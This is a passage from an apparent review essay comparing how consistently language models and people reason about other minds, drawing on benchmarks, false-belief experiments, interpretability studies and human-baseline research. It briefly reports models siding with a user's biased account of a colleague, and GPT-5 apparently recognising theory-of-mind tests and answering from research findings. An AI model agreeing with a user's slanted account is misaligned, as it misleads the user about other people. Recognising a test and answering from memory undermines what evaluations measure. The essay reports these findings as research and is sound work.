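| Two roommates | 150 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Several people's requests | 100 | 77.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
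| Safety | 100 | 78.0% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| Specific household norms | 100 | 85.0% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest average score but leads in only three of the six editions. That the leader changes between editions is weak evidence that the models have different strengths, because each score is based on 100 or 150 episodes and has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the engaged-couple edition by a single episode, and even Opus 5.5's eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in the safety edition could be due to chance.

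The first three editions come closest to changing only the context, since they test the same 15 social skills in different homes. However, each home has its own episodes, which may not be equally hard. Five of the six models in the table did best with the older couple, which suggests that those episodes are easier. Human scores would help show whether they are.

The software around a model can also reverse which of two homes looks easier. Before GPT-5.6 Sol had a tool to search its memories, it read the full text of earlier scenes and passed 62% of episodes with the older couple and 79% with the roommates. With the tool, it passed 84% with the couple and 75% with the roommates.

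The researchers added the edition about several people's requests after early tests showed that models struggled with such requests, so it is harder by design. Theory of mind was also among the weakest skills. The best models from six providers averaged 66% on it, compared with 87% on remembering and using personal information, but the two skills require different things.

A small check within the study is a better test of robustness. The edition on household norms follows a family's Lunar New Year customs, and the researchers reversed the stated norm in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven models passed the original episodes a total of 57 times, and in 56 of those cases they also passed the reversed version. Unlike GPT-4 with Ullman's stories, these models changed their answers when a small edit required it. These edits were easier to handle, though,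 because the robot was explicitly told the new rule.

### Judging someone from a one-sided account

People often ask an assistant about someone it has never observed. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, from November 2026, tests this situation. The researchers give a simulated character a hidden motive and have it interact with other simulated characters, one of whom represents the user. That character then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the motive.

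According to 凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the team tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples. Models were clearly more accurate when they could read the whole interaction than when they had only the user's version, and they were even less accurate when that user was biased. For example, if an employee complains that a colleague is targeting them when the colleague is trying to help, the model might agree with the employee. More conversation didn't always correct the mistake, because models tended to stick to their earlier conclusions.

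The user's account makes the task harder for anyone because it contains less information than the full interaction. If an employee leaves out every sign that the colleague meant well, a careful listener might reasonably draw the wrong conclusion too. 凤凰网 also reports that models often needed more detail than people to identify the motive. This suggests that the missing information isn't the whole problem, but 凤凰网 gives no human scores. The most useful comparison would give people and models the same biased accounts and let them ask the same number of questions.

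## Why wording changes a model's answer

The tests described so far show when a model's answers change, but not why. Outside researchers can't inspect the calculations inside GPT-5, so those looking for causes use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then see the exact probability of each possible next word, or alter the model's internal state while it runs.

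Studies from 2026 suggest that a verb such as "thinks" pushes models towards one answer, regardless of what the character saw. They also suggest that the model components that register an outdated belief respond to outdated photographs and computer code too, so these components don't seem to be specific to minds.

### One story with two endings

Much of this research uses 192 passages that Sean Trott and others wrote for a 2023 study. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her or is out buying snacks. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the reader supplies the next word. With either ending, the right answer is "fridge" if David saw the move and "garage" if he didn't. There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions also vary which place is mentioned first,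 so always naming the last place mentioned is right only 50% of the time.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open-weight models and compared their answers with those of 613 people, who had each completed one passage. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move.

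The 34% figure reflects the sample as much as language models in general, because none of the 41 models had more than about 32 billion parameters. The seven larger models the researchers added were all sensitive to what the character had seen, but still scored only 58% to 73%.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether patterns in text could explain how people answer. They predicted people's answers from each model's probabilities, and for every model the prediction improved when they added what the character had seen. So what these models had learned from text didn't fully account for people's sensitivity to what others know.

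### What "thinks" does to the answer

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models. Larger models did better when a character had a false belief but worse when the belief was true. The choice of verb explains much of this pattern.

The table converts their results for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, into the share of answers that named the original place (the garage, in David's story). Each figure covers 48 passages and comes from the end of the main training phase, before any chatbot training.

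| Model size (parameters) | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |
| **Correct answer** | **100%** | **0%** | **100%** | **0%** |

For the 13-billion model, the verb mattered more than what the character had seen. Changing "goes to get" to "thinks" raised the share of answers naming the original place by 40 points when the character had missed the move and by 71 points when they had seen it. When the character missed the move instead of seeing it, that share rose by 13 points with "thinks" and 44 with "goes to get". A test with only false beliefs, like Kosinski's first set, would have hidden this bias, and the model would have scored 94% on "thinks"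 questions.

The 32-billion-parameter model relied more on what the character had seen than on the verb. But it is unclear whether the verb affects larger models less, since Trott and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no reliable trend.

Both teams trace the effect to ordinary usage. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store will usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" hints that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on many such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. People pick up the hint too. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" made people more likely to name the original place, by an amount near the middle of the range for models. The bias is therefore poor evidence of a difference between models and people.

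The ending "goes to get" also hints at the answer, because David can only get the wine from where it really is. That may be why the 7-billion-parameter model named the garage only 4% of the time with this ending, even when David had missed the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that two verbs are too few and suggest adding others, such as "believes" and "assumes". Comparing "goes to get" with "looks for" would show how much of the effect comes from the action verb.

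To check that the verb itself causes the change, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal state of the chatbot version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They recorded this state at the end of passages that differed only in the verb, and averaged the differences to get a "think vector". Adding this vector to "goes to get" passages improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true ones, much as the word "thinks" would have. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages improved answers about true beliefs. They built each vector without the scenario they were testing, so it couldn't have contained the answer. Unexpectedly, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy slightly instead of leaving it unchanged.

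Further training changed the pattern without removing it. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better on false beliefs with the action verb. Training to reason instead widened the gap between the verbs and lowered accuracy on true beliefs. OpenAI's o3-mini shifted in a similar way when it reasoned for longer. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored the probability of the next word, so their result shows how training to reason changed the answers models give without reasoning first.

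If the verb is the cause, rewording a question should hurt performance most in two cases: when a well-informed character "thinks" something, and when a misinformed one goes to get something. Moving the story from a hotel to a hospital shouldn't change the verb's effect, provided the verbs stay the same. Slater and colleagues used the same verbs for each goal in every setting, so the effect of "thinks" can't explain why models did better in the hotel than at the wedding.

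### How the ability develops in training

The developers of OLMo 2 also released copies of the models saved at many points during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies to track the ability as it appeared, and compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on far less text.

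Neither size nor the amount of training text was enough alone to raise a model above chance on false-belief tests. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance, and the 1-billion OLMo 2 model never improved much even with 4 trillion. Only the 7-billion and 13-billion OLMo 2 models rose above chance, and they did so late in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion model did well on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false beliefs.

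Near the end of its main training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy abruptly rose to just over half on false-belief passages with an action verb and fell below half on true-belief passages with "thinks". Both changes mean that the model named the original place more often, so some of its apparent progress on false beliefs may have been a growing tendency to treat characters as mistaken.

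Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the garage. It was also more likely to name the garage if David had missed the move, although what David saw doesn't affect what Marta knows.

The model's performance on factual questions was also uneven. It learned to report where the wine started and ended up before it did well on false beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events. It could also identify Marta as the one who moved the wine to the fridge. But when asked who had put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David, and rewording the questions to match each other did not change this.

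A model with these weaknesses should do worse when a story has more people in it, particularly if they know different things and the question is about someone who knows the truth. Moving the same people and events to a different building should reduce its accuracy less.

### Finding the components that register an outdated belief

These studies show which wording changes a model's answers but reveal little about how it reaches correct ones. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines this in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

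A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier words to the current one. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all. To find out what each head contributes, the researchers used causal mediation, which transplants a component's output from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. One comparison works like this:

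1. Run the model on a story in which Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, drives away, and misses its move to Juniper Lane. Asked where Alice would go to find the truck, the model should answer "Elm Avenue".
2. Run it on a story in which the truck moves the other way, from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, while Alice watches. The right answer is again "Elm Avenue".
3. Run the second story again, but replace the output of one head at the last token with that head's output from the first story.
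4. Measure whether the model shifts towards "Juniper Lane".

The right answer is the same in both stories, so a head that carried only the name of the street would change nothing. A shift towards Juniper Lane means the head carried the information that Alice's belief was out of date, because an outdated belief in the second story would be about Juniper Lane.

The researchers measured the shift in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

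shift = (logit of other answer − logit of correct answer, after the transplant) − (the same difference before it)

If the correct street leads by 5 before the transplant and by 2 after it, the shift is −2 − (−5), or 3. The researchers averaged this shift over many pairs of stories for each head.

The heads with the largest effects were in layers 29 to 35. When the researchers instead kept Alice's belief equally up to date in both stories and changed the right answer, the most influential heads were mainly in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98). Some heads therefore seem to register whether the belief is outdated, and later ones seem to retrieve the matching place.

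### Why photographs matter

A photograph of the truck taken on Elm Avenue still shows Elm Avenue after the truck has moved. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Alice's belief, but it involves no mind. Psychologists have long used such photographs to separate reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about outdated information in general. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as a sign that the brain has specialised machinery for reasoning about beliefs.

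Sahin and colleagues repeated their procedure with photographs and short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. Largely the same heads registered the mismatch in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief task had a correlation of 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and 0.87 with those in the code task.

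The same heads could carry different signals in different tasks. To test this, the researchers calculated how the output of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and applied that difference to stories about beliefs. It shifted the answers by 23.2 logits more than a random change of equal size, compared with 20.9 for a difference calculated from the belief stories. The difference calculated from code shifted them by 15.6. A signal taken from photographs shouldn't have had this effect if the heads worked only on beliefs. A simpler explanation is that they detect mismatches between a record and the world in general.

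The sharing is only partial, though. Signals from beliefs had 68% as much effect on photographs as signals from photographs did, and only 36% as much effect on code as signals from code did. Because the researchers looked for components that the tasks share, they may have missed others that deal only with beliefs.

The mismatch signal seems to work partly by directing later heads to the old place or the new one. Adding it to stories in which the character knew the truth cut accuracy from 93% to 64%. Removing it from false-belief stories made the later heads draw more on the new place but lowered accuracy only from 97% to 94%, so the model must have other ways to reach the right answer.

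In the stories, the outdated answer was always the place mentioned first, so heads that merely tracked position could have looked like mismatch detectors. The researchers checked this with Python programs in which the right answer stayed at the same position, and the heads' effects persisted. However, all the stories came from three templates, and the researchers ran only part of the analysis on another model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. They found similar groups of heads for beliefs and photographs in that model but didn't test whether the signal transferred between tasks.

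If the same heads act as a general detector for food trucks, photographs and Python, replacing a hotel with a hospital shouldn't affect them much. Changes that make it harder to work out whether a belief is out of date should matter more, such as a second move, a misleading message or an unstated update. The edited stories that GPT-5 and other reasoning models got wrong contained an unstated update, because the reader had to infer that the character would see the object on returning. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since Sahin and colleagues haven't traced the heads on such stories.

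Neither this explanation nor the one based on verbs explains why models would do worse in scenarios set at a wedding than in those set in a hotel. If that difference is real, the word associations that Slater and colleagues proposed are a more likely cause.

### Other accounts of the same ability

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a compatible mechanism in Meta's Llama-3-70B, with further results from Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, then uses the labels to find the right drink when asked a question. If the text says one character can watch the other, the model adds a signal linking the two and uses it to update what the observer believes.

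If this is right, changing the names or drinks in a story should make little difference, because the labels record only order. Leaving out the sentence about who can watch whom should matter more. But the researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains its successes better than its failures.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models from three families on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the models store the colours in a form that doesn't distinguish belief from fact. A separate signal, which arises when the model reaches the question, selects which colour to report. Swapping this signal made a model switch between Anna's colour and the real one every time.

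In one model, the signal learned from "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so replacing one belief verb with another should be less likely to change the model's answer than replacing it with "goes to get". A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that a similar signal also separates reality from paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. This is further evidence for a general mechanism, although the models in that study had only about 3 billion parameters.

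In the sentences about Anna, her belief always conflicts with reality, so the experiment can't distinguish a signal that selects her version of events from one that detects that her version is wrong. Repeating it with true beliefs would help, because a signal that selects her version should still appear when she is right, while a mismatch detector should not respond.

### How much of this applies to GPT-5

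There is less evidence for larger models. The effect of "thinks" appeared in all seven of the larger models that Trott and colleagues tested, and the labelling mechanism appeared in a model with 405 billion parameters, but the analysis of photographs and code comes mainly from one model with 14 billion. Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on a simple test of who saw what, but a perfect score doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

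Newer models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This could counteract the initial effect of the word "thinks", because the model can recheck what David saw. It could also strengthen that effect if the model classifies the question as a false-belief test.

GPT-5 sometimes recognises tests of how it reasons about other people. In a coloured-container problem in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Alice puts her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the containers. GPT-5 put the chance that Alice would look in the blue container first at 80–85%, while people put it at 59–71%. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80–90% of people chose the original container. GPT-5 may have taken its estimate partly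 from psychology papers instead of working out what Alice would do. If so, disguising the test should change its answers more than changing a verb would.

Models may also make errors because they lack knowledge of the physical world. Keller and Eisenmann describe research that attributes many errors on edited stories to this rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. If so, stating the missing fact in the story should correct the answer, but it should help little when the word "thinks" misled the model.

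Researchers could test several of these explanations on frontier models without access to their parameters. They could give GPT-5 or a newer model the 192 passages, with and without time to reason, and add versions with other verbs, a disguised plot, or a sentence stating what the character can see. If changing the verb were the only edit that affected the answers, larger models would probably share the bias found in small ones. If disguising the plot had a larger effect, it would be more likely that the model was recognizing the test.

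## How consistent people are

People's answers also change with details that shouldn't matter, although Slater and colleagues treated people as a steady standard when they called GPT-5 less robust. In one set of everyday problems, 79% of people expected coffee on a table to get colder, but fewer than 1% expected the same of stew. Adults also often ignore what a speaker can see, even when they know it, and their score on one theory-of-mind test poorly predicts their score on another. These findings don't show that people are less consistent than GPT-5, because hardly any studies have measured both in the same way.

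### Coffee and stew

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects. Each problem has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The problems are about objects, places and directions, so they measure how consistently people reason in general rather than about minds specifically.

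People were right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Minor changes, such as a different food, often caused both people and models to fail.

| What is on the table when Ali turns on the stove | Does it get warmer or colder? | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Colder | 79% |
| Stew | Colder | Under 1% |

A score under 1% is far below guessing, so nearly everyone must have read the stew story in the same unintended way. They probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, a reasonable guess about why a story would mention a stove. If this excuses people's errors, it may also excuse those of the reasoning models that failed when a flower was "on" a suitcase, since they too may have read more into the story than intended.

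People's accuracy also depended on the form of the question. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could usually work out that it had been on the table, but when told that it was on the table and asked what happened to it, they often got it wrong. They also did slightly better on compass questions about distant places such as Chicago (64%) than about nearby objects such as a painting (58%), even though both stay in the same compass direction when Ali turns around.

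Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people were just careless by repeating, later in the session, the questions that each person in a second group got wrong. People's accuracy on the first and second presentations correlated at 0.60. Many people repeated their mistakes and wrote justifications for them, so carelessness can't explain all the errors. Because Studdiford and Lupyan repeated only the questions people got wrong, the results don't show how often people repeat a correct answer. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another, so the correlation is best treated as approximate.

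The researchers conclude, partly from evidence about components inside the open models, that people and models both rely on matching patterns. People's answers alone can't establish this, but they do show that irrelevant content affects people as well as models. The two most accurate models avoided many of the mistakes that people made.

### Knowing what a speaker can see and not using it

The evidence about social reasoning is similar. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) argues that even adults don't reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do. In the experiment, a participant and a "director", who worked for the researchers, sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which only the participant could see. The director told the participant which objects to move.

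In one round, the director and the participant could both see a cassette tape, but only the participant could see a roll of tape. When the director asked for "the tape", it therefore had to be the cassette. Participants tried to move the object hidden from the director in 30% of such cases, but never in a control condition where that object didn't fit the instruction. Given four chances to make this mistake, 71% of participants made it at least once and 46% at least twice. The quarter who made it exactly once could evidently take the director's view, but didn't always do so.

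In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, Hawkins and Goodman (2016) suspected that the scripted instructions were partly to blame. A speaker who knows some objects are hidden usually gives more detail, so a listener may reasonably expect that detail. They ran the game online, first with the original script and then with directors who chose their own words. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) repeated the comparison with 116 pairs of people.

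| Study | Director's instructions | Cases in which the listener chose the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar and colleagues | Scripted | 30% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Scripted | 43% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Own words | 24% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Scripted | 51% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Own words | 20% |

Directors who chose their own words wrote descriptions such as "the clear audio cassette tape", and listeners made far fewer mistakes. Listeners also adapted, and in the larger study their error rate fell from 43% in the first critical round to 30% in the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the two players were dividing the work sensibly, because taking someone else's view requires effort and a listener who expects precise instructions can do less of it.

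This may explain the errors, but people are still inconsistent. A listener who considered only what the director could see would never choose an object hidden from the director, however vague the instruction. In the 2016 scripted game, six of eight listeners chose a hidden pencil eraser when asked for "the eraser", but only one of seven chose a hidden toy mouse when asked for "the mouse". In a simpler version with plain shapes, listeners given deliberately ambiguous instructions almost never chose the hidden objects.

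The listeners in the 2016 study had all passed a quiz on what the director couldn't see. Like GPT-5 on SimpleToM, they knew what someone was unaware of but often failed to use that knowledge. The difficulty also seems to involve perspective in particular. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* reports that adults made more errors when following the speaker's perspective than when following an arbitrary rule.

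### One test is a poor guide to another

People who do well on one social test often don't do well on others, as one would expect them to if people differed in a single general social ability. In a common test called Strange Stories, people explain why characters say things that aren't literally true. In another, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they judge what people are feeling from photographs of their eyes. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between scores on the two tests across 27 samples. Research comparing these tests includes children and autistic people, so the figure may not describe typical adults exactly. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, found that various tests were unrelated in preschoolers, school-aged children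 and adults.

Poor tests could produce the same result. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies that used 75 different measures. The measures often failed to correlate, but Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that unreliable measurement was usually another possible explanation. A test's reliability, from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences in its scores that reflects real differences between people. It limits how strongly two tests can correlate:

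observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. For it to appear as 0.089, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.18, which would make the tests almost useless. Unreliability therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation for that pair.

Easy tests also lower correlations, because they can't separate people who all score near the top. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* compares a story test for adults with a picture test. The correlation was 0.47 for the total score but 0.08 for first-order beliefs, where almost everyone did well.

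Results are more coherent on a newer test described by Apperly and colleagues, for which young adults wrote stories about social situations that mattered to them and decided which answers were right. The results of 2,612 adolescents and adults on nine of these stories fitted a single underlying ability. But people's success on a story also depended on how similar they were to its author in background and in traits linked to conditions such as autism. The best performers were the least affected. Context therefore changed how well people did on a plainly social task, and the results suggest that it affects some people much more than others.

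These findings weaken but don't refute Slater and colleagues' suggestion that success reflects one general ability in people but perhaps not in models. A correlation shows whether the same people score well on different tests, not how they solve the problems. If everyone relied on one general ability and had exactly the same level of it, their scores would differ only by chance and the tests wouldn't correlate.

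### People and GPT-5 in two strategy games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. In the study, 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models played one of two games against a computer. In both games, a player does well by predicting the opponent's next move. The people believed they were playing against another person.

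In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's choices and considers what the employee expects it to do. The table shows the average points per round.

| Player | Ordinary instructions | Told to predict the employer's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
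| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

The difference between GPT-5 and people could easily be due to chance. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 did much worse than people, but it did about as well as they did when it was told to make a prediction first.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents. The simplest followed its own habits, the second tried to outguess a player who follows habits, and the third tried to outguess a player like the second. People played 40 rounds against each opponent, while each run of GPT-5 played against only one.

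GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. On a scale from −1 (losing every round) to 1 (winning every round), people's average fell by about 0.03 with each step up in the opponent's sophistication, while GPT-5's rose by about 0.06. People were steadier if judged only by how much the scores changed. But GPT-5's scores changed because it did even better against the more sophisticated opponents, which isn't a weakness. Slater and colleagues' measure has the same problem, since it penalises a model for doing unusually well in one setting as much as for doing badly.

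Sohail and colleagues also used the players' choices to estimate how many steps ahead they were reasoning. GPT-5 adjusted correctly to all three opponents, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. By this measure, GPT-5 was more consistent than people, but the estimate leaves out the 45% of rounds in which players seemed to have no firm belief about their opponent.

The conditions also favoured the models. People had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors and four in the other game, and they had to remember earlier rounds. The models had no time limit and could read the results of the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same history would have strengthened their claims.

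Runs of the same model were nearly identical, so a hundred runs of GPT-5 show only how one player behaves. People varied widely, for example in how often they switched between working and shirking. The human average, as in the study by Slater and colleagues, can hide how inconsistent each person is.

### What makes a human baseline look better or worse

Screening out participants usually raises the human score. Suppose 80 of 100 people understand a task and score 85%, while the other 20 are confused and guess between two answers. Removing the confused people raises the average from 78% to 85%. It also makes the scores more uniform, so people look more consistent. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 of 162 people, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. Hawkins and colleagues excluded 26 of the 142 pairs who finished, mainly for confusion, breaking the rules or repeated errors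 on easy items. Such exclusions are reasonable, but researchers rarely apply the same rules to models.

Low motivation has the opposite effect. Someone who could score 90% on two-choice questions but guesses on a fifth of them will score about 82%. If they guess mostly towards the end, whichever setting comes last will look harder. Payment might help. People who played MindGames earned extra for winning, while those who played rock-paper-scissors received a fixed £18 for a two-hour session that included the game. Neither study tested how much the payment mattered.

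The pilot by Slater and colleagues suggested that the interface can affect people's scores as much as their reasoning does. Listeners in the grid game chose hidden objects about half the time at first, but almost never once the researchers simplified the display and the objects. Neither score is the "true" human level, so a model could score above people in one version and below them in the other.

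Expertise in social reasoning is hard to define. If people understand others like themselves best, as the newer story test suggests, the most suitable experts may be people who resemble the characters. The human scores on SI-Bench and FANToM came from students, who might do worse on stories about retired farmers, regardless of their training.

Small samples make these problems worse, and testing too few items can mislead as much as testing too few people. In the 2016 scripted game, which had 14 pairs of players, 93% of listeners chose a hidden object at least once. When Hawkins and Goodman left out the three hardest of the eight items, the figure fell to 43%.

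Some participants may also ask a chatbot for the answers. If people score 71% on their own and a fifth of their answers come from a model that scores 90%, the measured human score rises to about 75%, and the "human" pattern of errors becomes more like the model's. Screening can make this worse, because people who use a chatbot are more likely to pass a difficult practice task.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for such participants by measuring how closely each person's answers matched those of two models. They found no separate group with unusually close matches, which would have been suspicious. The check could still miss a few cheats, or people who asked for help with only some questions. They collected the main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can complete online studies by themselves became common. Testing people in person, as Sohail and colleagues did for the employee game, is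 safer.

### Measuring people and models in the same way

A fair comparison of consistency would give people and models the same information, the same time to think and the same practice. If people use pictures and models use text, some people should also try the text version, and models that can read images should try the pictures. Any rule for excluding people should also apply to models.

Each person would also need to attempt the same goals in several settings. In Slater and colleagues' game, six goals in five settings would take about 100 minutes at the original pace, which would fit into two sessions. People may remember solutions from earlier settings, whereas a model starts each run with no memory of the others. Varying the order of the settings between people would stop this learning from favouring any one setting, and changing the names would make the repetition less obvious. Remembering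 solutions would still make people look more consistent, because someone who has solved a goal once is likely to solve it again.

Some tasks should appear twice in the same setting, whether or not the subject solved them the first time, to account for ordinary fluctuation in the subject's results. In the invented example below, the percentages show how often a second attempt at a goal has the same result as the first.

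| Subject | Same setting | Different setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| Model | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The model is more repeatable than the person in both columns, but changing the setting affects it more. Researchers need to report both results, because repeating tasks only in the same setting would show just that the model is more consistent, and the last column alone would show just that it is less robust.

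They would also have to decide beforehand which changes shouldn't matter, and then check that people agree. The stew story shows that a detail that seems irrelevant to the writer can easily change what readers think is going on.

Some social questions have no single right answer. Apperly and colleagues describe a test in which adults interpreted a picture of a man with his daughter. Without context, 60% judged that he was focused on what she was saying, and 20% that he was worried about news he had to give her. When other participants read that he was about to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% judged that he was worried. Each group had only 20 people, but the change is large. People were right to change their answers because the new information was relevant.

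A model that chose the less popular answer without the context wouldn't necessarily be wrong either. For questions like this, researchers could put the same picture in a different frame or reword the options, and check whether each person or model gives the same answer as before.

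## What a human-level score supports

GPT-5's score in the game designed by Slater and colleagues is good evidence that it would also beat people at the same game in a new setting. The score is much weaker evidence that, in ordinary use, GPT-5 would understand people as well as a person does, because that conclusion depends on four further assumptions, any of which could be false even if the score is accurate.

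### From a score to a use

Suppose a hotel chain reads that GPT-5 outperformed people and decides to let it handle guests' requests. The managers are assuming that:

- the tested settings represent the situations the model will face
- the tasks measure an understanding of people, and not some other skill that helps with the tasks
- success in the test's format predicts what the model will do in its new job
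- the model fails in much the same way as people do, so that equal scores mean equal trouble.

The game includes a hotel, but nobody in it speaks, and the characters go wherever the player sends them. Real guests phrase the same request in many different ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents usually coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

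It is easy to overlook the assumption that a model will fail where a person would. A manager knows roughly which requests confuse a new employee and can check those more carefully, but that experience may not help with a model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, analysed the results of 22 models on a set of very hard science questions. The questions that were hard for the models were often not the ones the question writers had labelled as hard. Different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or the labels may have been wrong.

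It can also be useful for a model to fail on different cases from people, because a human reviewer can then catch its mistakes. If the model and the reviewer each misjudge 20% of cases independently, both will be wrong in only 4% of them. If they misjudge the same cases, the reviewer will catch none of the model's mistakes, and both will be wrong in 20%. People and models share some mistakes, so the true figure is probably between 4% and 20%.

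### What the tasks measure

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

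Testing Hans in another town would not have exposed his reliance on his questioners' cues, because the new questioners would also have known the answers. Consistent scores across settings are therefore weak evidence of the intended ability if every setting contains the same unintended cue.

Tests of human social understanding have the same problem. A 2007 experiment seemed to show that infants prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it back down. Other researchers later noticed that the climber bounced only after it was helped, and found that infants' choices depended on the bounce. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

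Mitchell and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models used unintended methods by asking them to state the rule behind each visual puzzle they solved. When their solutions were correct, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. At those rates, if a model and a person each solved 80% of the puzzles, the model would have the intended rule for 56% of all puzzles and the person for 72%. Their equal scores could become a 16-point gap in a new context where only the intended rule worked. These figures only illustrate the risk, because the puzzles weren't about people and the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

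### Matching people's answers and matching their methods

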